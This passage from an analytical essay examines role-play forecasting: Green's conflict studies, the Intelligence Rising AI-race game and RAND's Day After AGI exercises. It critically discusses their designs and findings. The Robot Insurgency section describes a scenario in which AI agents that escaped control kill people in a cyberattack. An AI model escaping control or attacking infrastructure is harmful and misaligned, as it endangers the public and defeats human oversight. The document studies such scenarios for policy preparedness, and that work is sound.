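Another possible bias is that three of the eight conflicts came from Armstrong's earlier research, which had already shown that role-playing worked on them. Without those three, the role-players average 66 percent, the unaided judges 43 and the game theorists 38. The gap between role-players and game theorists narrows only from 31 percentage points to 28.

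Armstrong reviewed the study and judged that its remaining biases mostly favored the game theorists, who were volunteers with a professional interest in doing well. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he had collected much of the role-play data and had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. But he recommended that someone who believed in game theory repeat the study, and Green made the same recommendation in his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002).

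Bolton objected that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the commentaries. Bolton is partly right, since the designer has to decide who the parties are and what they might do, and a modeler starts the same way. But the designer does not need to put a value on each outcome or work out an equilibrium. The game theorists also received the same descriptions and lists as the role-players, so a well-designed description cannot by itself explain why the role-players did better.

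### Why thinking about the roles is not enough

*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the common advice that negotiators should put themselves in the other side's shoes. Participants thought about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predicted the decision. The novices, 103 students of organizational behavior, were right in 33 percent of their forecasts, and the experts, 27 postgraduates at a naval school, were right in 31 percent. Chance accuracy was 28 percent. When groups of novices played the roles and dealt with one another, 60 percent of their decisions matched the real ones.

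So the role-players' advantage seems to come from having to deal with someone who wanted something different. Reading about the roles or trying to sympathize with them probably does not explain it, and discussion alone does not seem to either. Some of the unaided judges had talked the problem over in pairs, and Green's thesis found no sign that collaboration made forecasts more accurate.

Schelling's defense of games would predict this result. Someone thinking alone about a strike has to imagine an offer, the other side's reaction, the reply to that reaction, and so on. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong outcome. In a role-play, another person supplies the reaction. The Panalba case also fits, because it had no opponent and the game theorists did at least as well as the role-players.

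The football conflict is evidence against the idea that role-players forecast well only because they tend to settle and most real disputes end in a settlement. The real players went on strike for most of the season, and six of the ten role-playing groups arrived at a long strike. Nearly all the game theorists expected a strike, but they were evenly divided over whether it would be short, medium or long.

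The same blog post summarizes a different explanation from George Wright, another commentator. He thought people have useful experience of everyday conflicts but do not see its relevance until they are caught up in a role. If he is right, role-playing should work best for conflicts that resemble something the players have lived through. Most students have argued over money or tried to win over a committee, but none has commanded an army or run an AI laboratory.

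### Can students stand in for officials?

Student players did surprisingly well in these studies, and matching them to their roles made little difference. In the last of three sessions on the steel conflict, Green made students who considered themselves natural leaders chairmen and gave the financial and planning roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups in that session reached the decision made in the actual conflict, compared with five of the nine groups in the earlier sessions, where he had assigned roles at random.

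Only two groups contained people with relevant careers. These union negotiators, managers and professional mediators acted out the nurses' dispute for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement. When asked what would have happened next, both groups chose the real outcome. Two groups are too few to show whether professionals forecast better than students.

Green's results show that students can stand in for managers and union officials, and perhaps for the rulers of Iraq and Syria in one dispute, but not that they can stand in for a president who has secret intelligence and fears a catastrophe. In games about nuclear war, Pauly found experienced officials much more cautious than undergraduates. That difference could matter a great deal in a war even if it doesn't appear in a pay dispute. Governments in an AI race might be deciding whether to attack a rival's laboratories or halt their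 own most valuable industry.

### How far the result carries to an AI race

Green's findings answer part of Robert Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" and "ersatz history" in crisis games. Green's students were ersatz people, yet they reached the real decision about six times in ten. But Green described real events to them, whereas the designers of a game about an AI race have to invent the history, including how powerful the systems are and which country is ahead. If the designers get this wrong, the forecast may be false even if the players respond just as real governments would.

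Green's participants also chose from a list of possible decisions. The researchers wrote most of the lists after the conflicts had ended, when they could make sure that the real decision was among the options. Nobody can do this for an AI race. Players in a free-form game have no list and must think of the right move themselves, and Green did not test that ability.

An AI race would also involve a long series of decisions, whereas each of Green's conflicts led to one. If a role-play has a 62 percent chance of getting each decision right, independently of the others, its chance of getting five in a row right is 0.62⁵, or about 9 percent. If researchers ran many groups at each step and the most common decision was right seven times in eight, the chance would be about 51 percent. Both figures are probably too high for a real game, because an early wrong decision puts the players in a situation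 that the real governments never face.

In Green's thesis, the best alternative to role-playing was structured comparison with similar past conflicts. Experts who used it were right 45 percent of the time, more often than game theorists but less often than role-players. For an AI race, experts would have to choose comparisons such as the nuclear arms race, and they could easily disagree about which ones are close enough.

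Role-playing can reveal a serious risk even when its most likely outcome turns out to be wrong. Armstrong described a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judges put the chance of a canceled contract at 12 percent, while the role-playing forecast was 42 percent. An agreement was the more likely outcome under both methods, but the parties canceled the contract. A manager who had seen the higher figure would have had good reason to prepare for a cancellation.

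Before an AI race ends, researchers could score forecasts of smaller decisions within it, such as whether two governments will sign a proposed inspection agreement by a given date. They would need to have several groups act out the negotiation, then publish every result before the real outcome is known. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts.

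## Intelligence Rising and its 43 games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams make a long series of decisions about events that may never happen, whereas Green's role-players each made a single decision about a dispute that had already ended. The game's designers have studied 43 games, which gives some idea of what different groups tend to do in the same AI race.

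The game grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. That session "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Shahar Avin of CSER developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports on more than 30 early events, each with between 3 and 70 participants. In the free-form version, players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a mostly contented population living on a basic income, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. AGI had arrived, and informed sources put the chance that it was safe at 25 to 75 percent.

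Avin and colleagues wanted surprises, so they told players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was meant to be something the player thought only 10 percent likely. But the stories varied so much that the designers found it hard to identify patterns. They therefore used a fixed set of teams and wrote rules for research but left politics open, which made the game part free-form and part rigid.

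### The rules

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. A game has four to six turns, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, gives the basic rules. Each team takes two policy actions per turn, at least one of them in public. An action can be almost anything, such as passing a law, bribing a scientist or blockading a port. To carry out their actions, teams draw on a budget and on their scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence) and cyber power.

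Research follows a technology tree, in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Every turn, a team must assign all its researchers, called "talent" in the game, either to basic research or to products and capabilities. Success brings immediate rewards. On the slides, a general language model earns its developer another unit of talent, a text-completion product adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds to soft power.

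The technologies at the top of the tree are AGI and "comprehensive AI services", a collection of AI services that together could be as powerful as AGI. The designers call both radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if one of its powers or its budget stays at least 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if a shared score for global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A dice roll normally decides whether the final system is safe.

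Often more than one team reaches the top of the tree on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system had a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 70 percent with one developer, 49 percent with two and 34 percent with three.

### A turn, step by step

The following turn is invented, but most of its moves come from the designers' examples. In it, Alphabet leads in research and China in cyber power.

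The teams first negotiate. China proposes joint work on AI safety, and Alphabet says it is interested. Each team then retires to choose its moves without knowing what the others will do:

- **Alphabet** publicly opens research centers in Europe and Africa to attract talent, and secretly strengthens its defenses against hackers. It puts most of its researchers on the next level of language models and a few on safety.
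- **China** publicly announces a safety research program, and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network and copy its research.
- **Tencent** recruits engineers through its popular video games, lobbies for access to foreign chips, and assigns its researchers as the Chinese government suggests.
- **The United States** offers more visas to AI researchers. An election is coming, so it spends its other action on helping the president's party.

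The facilitator resolves all of this at once. On the slides, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success. If the facilitator gives China three dice for its break-in and requires one success, China has a 70 percent chance of getting the research. If it succeeds, the facilitator tells the Chinese team in private, then announces the public news: Alphabet has a new model, automated propaganda is spreading, and global stability has fallen by a point.

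In the next turn, Alphabet will negotiate as if it were still well ahead. Schelling wanted separate teams to produce this kind of misunderstanding.

### How the study collected its findings

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence comes mainly from the memories of three facilitators. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap.

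The facilitators filled in a written form after 17 of the 43 games, describing the main events and ranking how strongly each of eleven themes had featured. They also wrote a client report for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, later gave the facilitators their own forms to reread. The facilitators separately listed what they remembered under three agreed questions, then met to group their answers.

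Listing answers separately was sensible, because one person's recollections could otherwise have shaped everyone else's. But the facilitators had exchanged lessons throughout the four years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

The paper mostly reports frequencies in words such as "often", "most games" and "quite a few games". Readers can't check these or dispute particular coding decisions, as Ludvik could with Pauly's counts. Memorable games probably also influenced the findings more than dull ones, especially among the 26 for which no form existed.

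### What the players did

National blocs formed in most games. Players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams usually sat at the same table and planned their moves together without being told to. The American government spent its early turns trying to win over the American companies, with less success. The companies wanted favors in return, such as light regulation, and acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did. Later in the game, governments tried to nationalize companies or form partnerships with them.

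Theft of research was among the most common events in the games. Often one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, so the second could steal what it had failed to develop. The victims frequently learned only near the end of the game that they had lost their lead.

In quite a few games, the bloc about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These were usually cyberattacks, but some attacks involved troops or autonomous weapons, and players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The invasions slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

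The sides agreed to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one side usually broke the agreement. More often, they raced until the last turns and then tried to negotiate. They either ran out of time or signed a hasty agreement, which sometimes collapsed into conflict within minutes.

Companies talked about safety far more than they worked on it. They urged governments to pay for safety research but put most of their own researchers on capabilities, then hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work once radically transformative AI was near. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, but that didn't guarantee a good outcome.

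### The choice to deploy

Most strikingly, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost every game, the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team that choice, so the players had not overlooked it. Many of them also came from backgrounds in which people worry about AI safety, so one would expect them to be more willing to wait than the average executive.

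The scoring may explain much of this. Suppose a team's system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. Waiting a turn would raise that to 90 percent, but a rival has an even chance of deploying first, with a system that is 60 percent likely to be safe. A team that cares only about winning would deploy now, because its chance of winning is 60 percent if it deploys and 45 percent if it waits.

Now suppose the team values its own victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at v. Waiting is then worth 0.45 + 0.3v, so the team should wait if it considers a rival's safe victory more than half as good as its own. The briefing slides give the losing teams no credit for a safe outcome. A player who follows them literally is like the most hostile teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

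The approaching end of the game also matters, because a team on the last turn of a four-hour workshop may have no time left to benefit from caution, while a real company that delays has years. Jones had the same worry about teams with only one move.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that some players paused AI development before reaching radically transformative AI, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. As far as the facilitators remember, however, no player paused once radically transformative AI was attainable. This fits Abraham and colleagues' result that cooperation is hardest to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive before a rival can react.

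### Which findings came from the rules

Some of the findings describe what players chose to do, but others describe what the designers or facilitators had decided would happen.

| Finding | What in the game favored it | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outran governments | Companies pull ahead unless governments act early | Rules |
| China nationalized companies more easily | American attempts had to pass extra checks | Rules |
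| Cooperation led to better endings | Facilitators judged the risks and narrated the ending | Adjudication |
| Teams raced | Victory for the developer, and rewards for each advance | Mostly rules |
| Companies left safety until late | Safety research used researchers who could be racing | Rules and players |
| Parties broke agreements | Facilitators could secretly ask each party whether it would defect | Rules and players |
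| Losing teams attacked | A rival's victory meant defeat, but no rule called for an attack | Players, with encouragement from the rules |
| National blocs formed | Companies had a nationality, but no duty to cooperate | Mostly players |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the first of these. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments regulated or planned ahead. They also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would take rapid change seriously and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. The companies' lead over governments in the game is therefore not evidence about real companies. The governments' failure to act early did come from the players. Some government teams were still working on misinformation when companies were about to automate much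 of the economy. But with only two actions per turn, even an alert government could not have done much.

The accelerated timeline was an assumption in the game's rules, but the designers came to think it had been closer to reality than their forecasts. The evidence for that comes from developments in AI research after 2019, and the 43 games added nothing to it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good futures almost always require coordination, and that military conflict never improves the final stage. The players decided whether to cooperate or fight, but the facilitators decided what followed, and they already believed that coordination made AI safer. The games are therefore not independent evidence that it does. The same problem affects the results on nationalization, which the paper recommends that governments consider early. Nationalization worked best in China partly because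 American teams had to overcome simulated opposition in Congress or the courts. The facilitators' rulings may be realistic, but evidence for that has to come from outside the game.

The formal victory conditions reward racing, but they can't be the whole explanation for it. The designers wrote them down only after the first structured version of the game. While playing that version, Avin and colleagues noticed that players in almost all games put as many resources as they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. However, they had played only a small number of games with the new system, and players who see a chart of locked technologies have a reason to unlock them whatever the reward for winning.

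Broken agreements are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the optional "defection check", the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Some players may consider cheating only because they were asked. Agreements can also fail often even when each party usually complies. If four parties each have an independent 16 percent chance of cheating, at least one will cheat about half the time.

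Bloc formation looks much more like a choice by the players, since the designers set up the government and the company as separate teams. It may still reflect what Western players believe about China rather than how Chinese companies behave. The facilitators observed that their mostly American and European players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The same doubt applies to their finding that the Chinese government was at least as careful about AI safety as the American one.

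Attacks by losing teams also came from the players, since no rule told them to start a war. But a team about to lose under these rules has little reason not to attack, because its score is no worse if the attack fails. The facilitators instead attribute the attacks to states' fear that, without a guarantee of independence, the winner would impose its values on them. They report games in which very good safety work came to nothing for this reason. One could test their explanation by running the same final turn with and without a credible promise that the losing states will survive. If attacks were just as common with the promise, the scoring would be the more likely cause.

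### What the games add to formal models

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that experts in international relations would have expected many of these patterns. Several of the patterns also match earlier results from the formal models, including the result that players may race even though they would all be better off holding back.

But in Abraham and colleagues' model, a country can only choose its pace. Players of Intelligence Rising also stole research, sabotaged rivals, nationalized companies and secretly broke agreements. Some of these moves would change the model's conclusions.

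In the model, reliable theft should calm the race, because it makes second place more valuable and reduces the lead a country can gain by accelerating. But the facilitators saw that a successful theft late in the game often led to a rush to deploy or to an attack. The model assumes that both countries know the odds of theft from the beginning, whereas players who had been robbed usually didn't know they had been. They raced as though their lead were safe, and then had one turn to respond.

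*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which cites the study of the 43 games, argues that an American superintelligence project would face a dilemma over security. Rivals will keep pace if their spies can get in, but they may attack the project if security keeps the spies out. Concentrating the work in a few places for security also makes the project easier to destroy. Both theft and attacks occurred in Intelligence Rising.

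The attacks also expose a gap in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which the threat of retaliation makes it safe to wait. In its AGI race, the loser cannot threaten retaliation because the winner dominates it completely. But the losing teams in Intelligence Rising still had armies and hackers on the turn before the leader finished, and they attacked rather than wait to be dominated. In principle, the prospect of such an attack could deter the leader from finishing, though in quite a few games it evidently did not.

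Formal modelers have begun to include these moves. Root already allows sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it won't use it to violate the rival's sovereignty. If the rival isn't convinced, it may start a preventive conflict. The paper examines several ways to signal restraint convincingly, including "tying hands", which means arranging to face a penalty for breaking the promise later. The facilitators came to see a similar problem as central. They concluded that a good outcome often requires agreements guaranteeing the autonomy of states with opposing ideologies, but admitted they didn't know what would stop the winner from breaking one.

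Recent papers also model secret defection. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments under an agreement simultaneously choose whether to pause or secretly advance, and monitoring may not catch a cheat in time. For simplicity, the model does not let a government stop once it has begun to advance, or punish a rival that has broken out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defection as all-or-nothing and assumes that an agreement collapses once anyone detects it. The paper acknowledges that real behavior would range from refusing a particular inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data center.

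A free-form game can represent everything in that range, since a player may refuse an inspection and see what happens. But the defection check in Intelligence Rising has the same limitation as the model, because it records only whether each party complies or tries to defect. The cheating that players improvise is more informative. For instance, a company might sign a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research is complete, then continue the work in secret.

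Nationalization changes who the players are. Abraham and colleagues assume that a government can direct its companies. In the games this was roughly true of China but often false of the United States, where a company could be both the government's best hope of winning and the party most likely to deceive it. A model with two governments and no companies cannot represent this situation. The games suggest that it is worth modeling, but they don't show how common it would be, because the facilitators' extra checks made American nationalization harder.

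The leaders in the games also behaved differently from those in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a state that is far enough ahead may pause while the laggard cuts corners. No leader in the 43 games held back a finished system because of safety concerns. Perhaps few leaders were ever far enough ahead, or perhaps the players valued victory more and feared catastrophe less than the states in the model do. The study doesn't include enough detail about each final turn to tell which explanation is right.

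In the games, military build-ups sometimes did less damage to stability than build-ups of cyber power. The facilitators suggest that this was because hacking capabilities, unlike armies, can grow in secret. They add that players seemed to think a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one.

### Who played, and who judged

The players were far from representative of governments and companies. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, many recruited by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI. In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Only four of the 43 groups came from AI companies,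 and the paper's list of client types does not include governments.

This could bias the results in either direction. People who fear an AI catastrophe may cooperate more readily than real leaders, in which case the real race would be worse than the games. But they have also read a lot about AI races and may act out the story they expect. For example, a player who believes that companies always neglect safety under pressure will probably neglect it when playing a company.

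The facilitators had even more influence. They designed the game, ran it, recruited new facilitators through their own networks, interpreted the results and wrote the paper. They acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They also differed over important rulings, such as what happens when a government nationalizes a company and how safe a final system is.

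The game's educational purpose adds to the problem. According to CSER, its aims include making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and teaching lessons from research on AI governance. Those are legitimate aims for a workshop, but because the game teaches the dangers of racing, the stories it produces about those dangers are mostly evidence that players learned the lesson.

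The choice of teams also left out small companies, which appear only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that start-ups were producing some of the best AI systems. The designers had tried other teams in the early free-form games and found that those without advanced research or the power to regulate it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome. This justifies using few teams in a four-hour game, but the facilitator decided how much effect the other teams had.

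American elections involve nearly all these difficulties. A dice roll settles an election every two turns, so the rules guarantee some disruption. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually did great damage to trust and agreements, but they also found that American players were not good at switching from one party's president to the other's. Gruetzemacher still applied the finding to the real world in an interview for Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), arguing that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". His conclusion may be correct, but the players' idea of a Republican president is poor evidence for it.

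### Later versions and evaluations

In 2023 the designers added a "Policy Tree", which gives players a set of policies for governing advanced AI, much as the technology tree gives them research to pursue. The study excludes games that used it. Those games would make a useful comparison because government teams in the older version struggled to invent effective policies. If governments still fell behind when given good options, a lack of ideas could not be the main reason.

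By March 2025, Axios reported, the teams could include OpenAI or DeepSeek, which partly addresses the complaint about missing start-ups. The designers had tried hard to shorten the game, but even a short version took about three hours. They also preferred to play in person because online players tended to start checking their email.

The designers have surveyed participants before and after play to measure how the game changes their views, but they had not published the results when the 2025 paper appeared. Such surveys can show whether the workshop teaches people something, but not whether the players behaved as real governments and companies would.

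Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising, has since moved into other subjects. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes a June 2026 session where the charity, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented *Science 2030*, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science.

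## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put all the players on the same side, usually as advisers to the American president, and give them a crisis that RAND's researchers wrote in advance. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players sit at separate tables as rival governments and companies.

Predd and colleagues chose crises because the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to predict in detail, that they think Washington is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies adopted beforehand. They expect American policy to develop through incidents that demand a response. Their goal, which Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes as "not prediction but preparedness", is to find out what the government should have ready.

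### How an exercise runs

Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each participant speaks for a department or agency but doesn't have to imitate its real head or stick to its interests. RAND gave the American team in its 1950s political games much the same freedom. The exercise therefore shows what participants think the United States should do, which may differ from what its officials would do.

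The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. An expert briefs the committee on the intelligence and the public reports, and answers questions. Participants discuss their objectives and the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, then recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

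A notetaker records the discussion. After several runs of a scenario, RAND analysts compare the notes and list the issues that determined decisions, as well as the capabilities and "playbooks" (ready-made plans) that participants wished they had.

According to Girven, the team had held 52 exercises by October 2025, when RAND published its first report on them. They used nine scenarios, with titles such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and took more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The largest set of results, published by Predd's colleagues in November 2026, covers 26 games about economic and social disruption. The program is much bigger than Intelligence Rising, which has 43 games, but its games are short and spread over many scenarios. Six of the games in the published results used Two Moonshots,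 the scenario closest to an AI race.

### Two Moonshots

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

Participants had to decide how much to believe each claim. China's deadline implied a technical judgment that AGI was a year away, which could have been wrong. The American company wanted help, so it had a reason to exaggerate. According to Predd and colleagues, participants stressed that the government needed to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad and have an established way of dealing with the companies that build it.

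Much of the discussion was about how to speed up American companies. Participants debated what was holding the companies back and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

Participants argued over exactly how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a durable advantage. Their views on this affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

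Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China that would protect people in both countries in the longer term.

The third disagreement was about how long the government had to respond, which depended on what participants took AGI to be. If AGI means a system that passes a certain test, the company in the second turn already has it. If it means a system that can do most of the economy's work, the government may still have months or years to act after the company's announcement. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would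 have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

Predd and colleagues treat these beliefs as the motives for the recommendations, which is plausible but hard to establish from a discussion. A participant who arrived convinced that America must beat China may have played down the risks because they conflicted with that goal. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the first-mover advantage will last and others that rivals will catch up within months, while keeping the rest of the briefing the same. If the groups recommended the same things, the beliefs would matter less than they appear to.

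### The exercise beside the model

The RAND center that runs these exercises also published Abraham and colleagues' model of the race. Like the countries in the model, participants were more willing to race the more they valued coming first and the less they feared the dangers. The exercises don't independently confirm the model, because both projects grew out of the same center's thinking, and Predd, the lead author of the Two Moonshots report, commented on the model. The result is also unsurprising, since people who fear AGI more would be expected to be less eager to race.

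The more interesting result is how much participants disagreed about things that the model takes as given.

| What the model takes as given | What participants had to judge |
|---|---|
| The first-mover advantage, A − B | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage |
| The harm from hurried development, c | How threats to humanity compare with falling behind China |
| The slower country's chance of winning, x | What holds companies back, and so what acceleration would achieve |
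| The chance per round that AGI does not arrive, p | Whether China could really reach AGI in 12 months |
| The arrival of AGI as a definite event | Whether the company's system was AGI at all |

Abraham and colleagues identify two ways to relax the assumption that both countries see the race alike: "incomplete information", where one country knows something that the other doesn't, and "differing perceptions", where both have the same information but draw different conclusions from it. Two Moonshots is an example of differing perceptions, since everyone in the room had heard the same briefing.

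Disagreements of this kind can change which game a government thinks it is in. Suppose two members of the committee agree that c is 10 and x is 0.3. One expects a lasting lead and puts A − B at 80, while the other expects China to copy the system quickly and puts it at 20. By the model's formula, the gain from accelerating against a restrained rival, before subtracting the cost of 10, is 16 for the first member and 4 for the second. Only the first member's gain exceeds the cost, so the first sees a prisoner's dilemma and the second a coordination game.

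Abraham and colleagues' call for common knowledge of the risks looks hard to meet, because a dozen or so people on the same side did not reach a common view in two hours. Better evidence, such as tests of what the company's system can do, might bring them closer. But tests wouldn't settle how much risk to humanity is worth accepting to stay ahead of China, which is partly a question of values.

A divided Washington is also a problem for Beijing. Suppose China's leaders put c at 25 and would prefer to hold back if America did, but see only a 50 percent chance that the cautious side will win the argument in Washington. That is below the 64 percent threshold from the earlier example, so China would race, even if the cautious side went on to win. The model can't represent this because it treats each country as a single actor.

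The participants who wanted an entente departed more sharply from the model. They had learned from the first briefing that China was trying to reach AGI within a year, which presumably counts as acceleration in the model. In the model, America should then race too, but these participants were willing to give up some advantage.

They may have thought that China could still be persuaded to negotiate away a program it had only just decided on, an option the model leaves out. Or they may have believed that two hurried programs would be more dangerous than one. As the worked example showed, that added danger can make restraint the best reply to a rival that is racing. Either reason would be worth adding to a model. But they may also have favored the entente because nobody was there to reject it.

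The exercise also continues after AGI arrives, which is where the model stops. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company says it has won, and the committee still has to decide whether to believe it, whether to support it and what to do about China. If the advantage of being first depends on those decisions, A is partly a result of policy, and governments can't look it up before they choose how fast to go.

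### Robot Insurgency and disputed facts

Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025, produced a similar split over China, but for a different reason. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants regarded the attack as an act of war if China was behind it, and in that case they wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent that had escaped control was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before it spread. They recognized that the government could hardly counter China and seek its help at the same time.

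The second turn confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. In all four runs, participants then said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand. So this disagreement was largely factual, unlike the one over safety in Two Moonshots. A real government might never get such a clear answer, or might get it only after mobilizing against China.

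In every run, some participants facing a rogue AI argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defenses, and wanted plans for developing and deploying these rapidly. They saw a catastrophe that had already begun as a reason to speed up at least some kinds of AI, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model the prospect of catastrophe is purely a reason for restraint. If both governments reasoned as these participants did, an AI disaster could restart a race that the fear of disaster had slowed.

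### What the design contributes

Some of the program's most consistent findings depend heavily on its design. Predd's colleagues report that in ten runs of Viral Uplift, a scenario about AI-designed biological weapons, recommendations consistently depended on participants' judgments about a few key issues. Predd and colleagues had reached almost the same conclusion about Robot Insurgency. But RAND's analysts search the notes for such issues, so they would probably find some in any serious discussion. The particular issues are more informative. In Viral Uplift, one was whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or transforms them.

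The same applies to the finding that the government is unprepared. The scenarios describe emergencies that existing institutions would struggle to handle, and the analysts then list the capabilities participants wish they had, without anyone having to pay for them or choose between them. Participants in all four runs of Robot Insurgency asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure. This shows that the need is obvious to people who think about the problem, but not that they would fund those systems ahead of other things.

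The courses of action need careful interpretation for a similar reason. RAND's researchers write them, and participants discuss them as proposals from their staffs. This is realistic, since cabinet members do work from staff papers, but an option may be popular because it was on the list. An idea that participants introduce themselves is better evidence of the kind of discovery that Schelling hoped for.

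Exercises in Europe show how much the script can determine players' concerns. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run, so the government's influence over the first developer no longer helps. These officials worried about confronting a national champion, whereas the committee in Two Moonshots faced a company asking for help. This contrast comes from the two scenarios, so it isn't evidence about whether Europeans and Americans think differently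 about AI companies.

The European officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a more routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. This may not be enough, since players in the early crisis game with three agreed stages instead argued about which stage they had reached.

### Who was in the room

RAND chose the two-hour format partly so that busy people could take part, and senior officials did. In Robot Insurgency, however, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The mix varied greatly between runs. All 11 members of the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

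Predd and colleagues mostly count the runs in which an issue came up, and they describe the views of "participants" without separating officials from analysts. Readers therefore can't easily compare the third and fourth groups for signs that officials are more cautious about confronting China over AI, as Pauly's officials were about nuclear weapons. Predd and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so a difference between the two groups would have been hard to interpret.

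Most invitees already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. RAND also included officials without technical expertise, because a real committee would have them. Even so, a real Principals Committee facing its first AI emergency might have no members who had thought about AGI as long as these participants had.

### A scripted China

The format's greatest limitation for understanding a race is that nobody plays China. In Two Moonshots, the briefing describes the Chinese program and the script determines the second turn. No player can accept, reject or pretend to accept an entente on China's behalf, or respond to a U.S. crash program by stealing the results or threatening war. Participants can imagine those reactions, but they don't have to deal with them.

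A Day After exercise isn't a game by Schelling's definition, because it has only one center of decision. It can't produce surprises like the late thefts and attacks in Intelligence Rising unless its writers have already thought of them.

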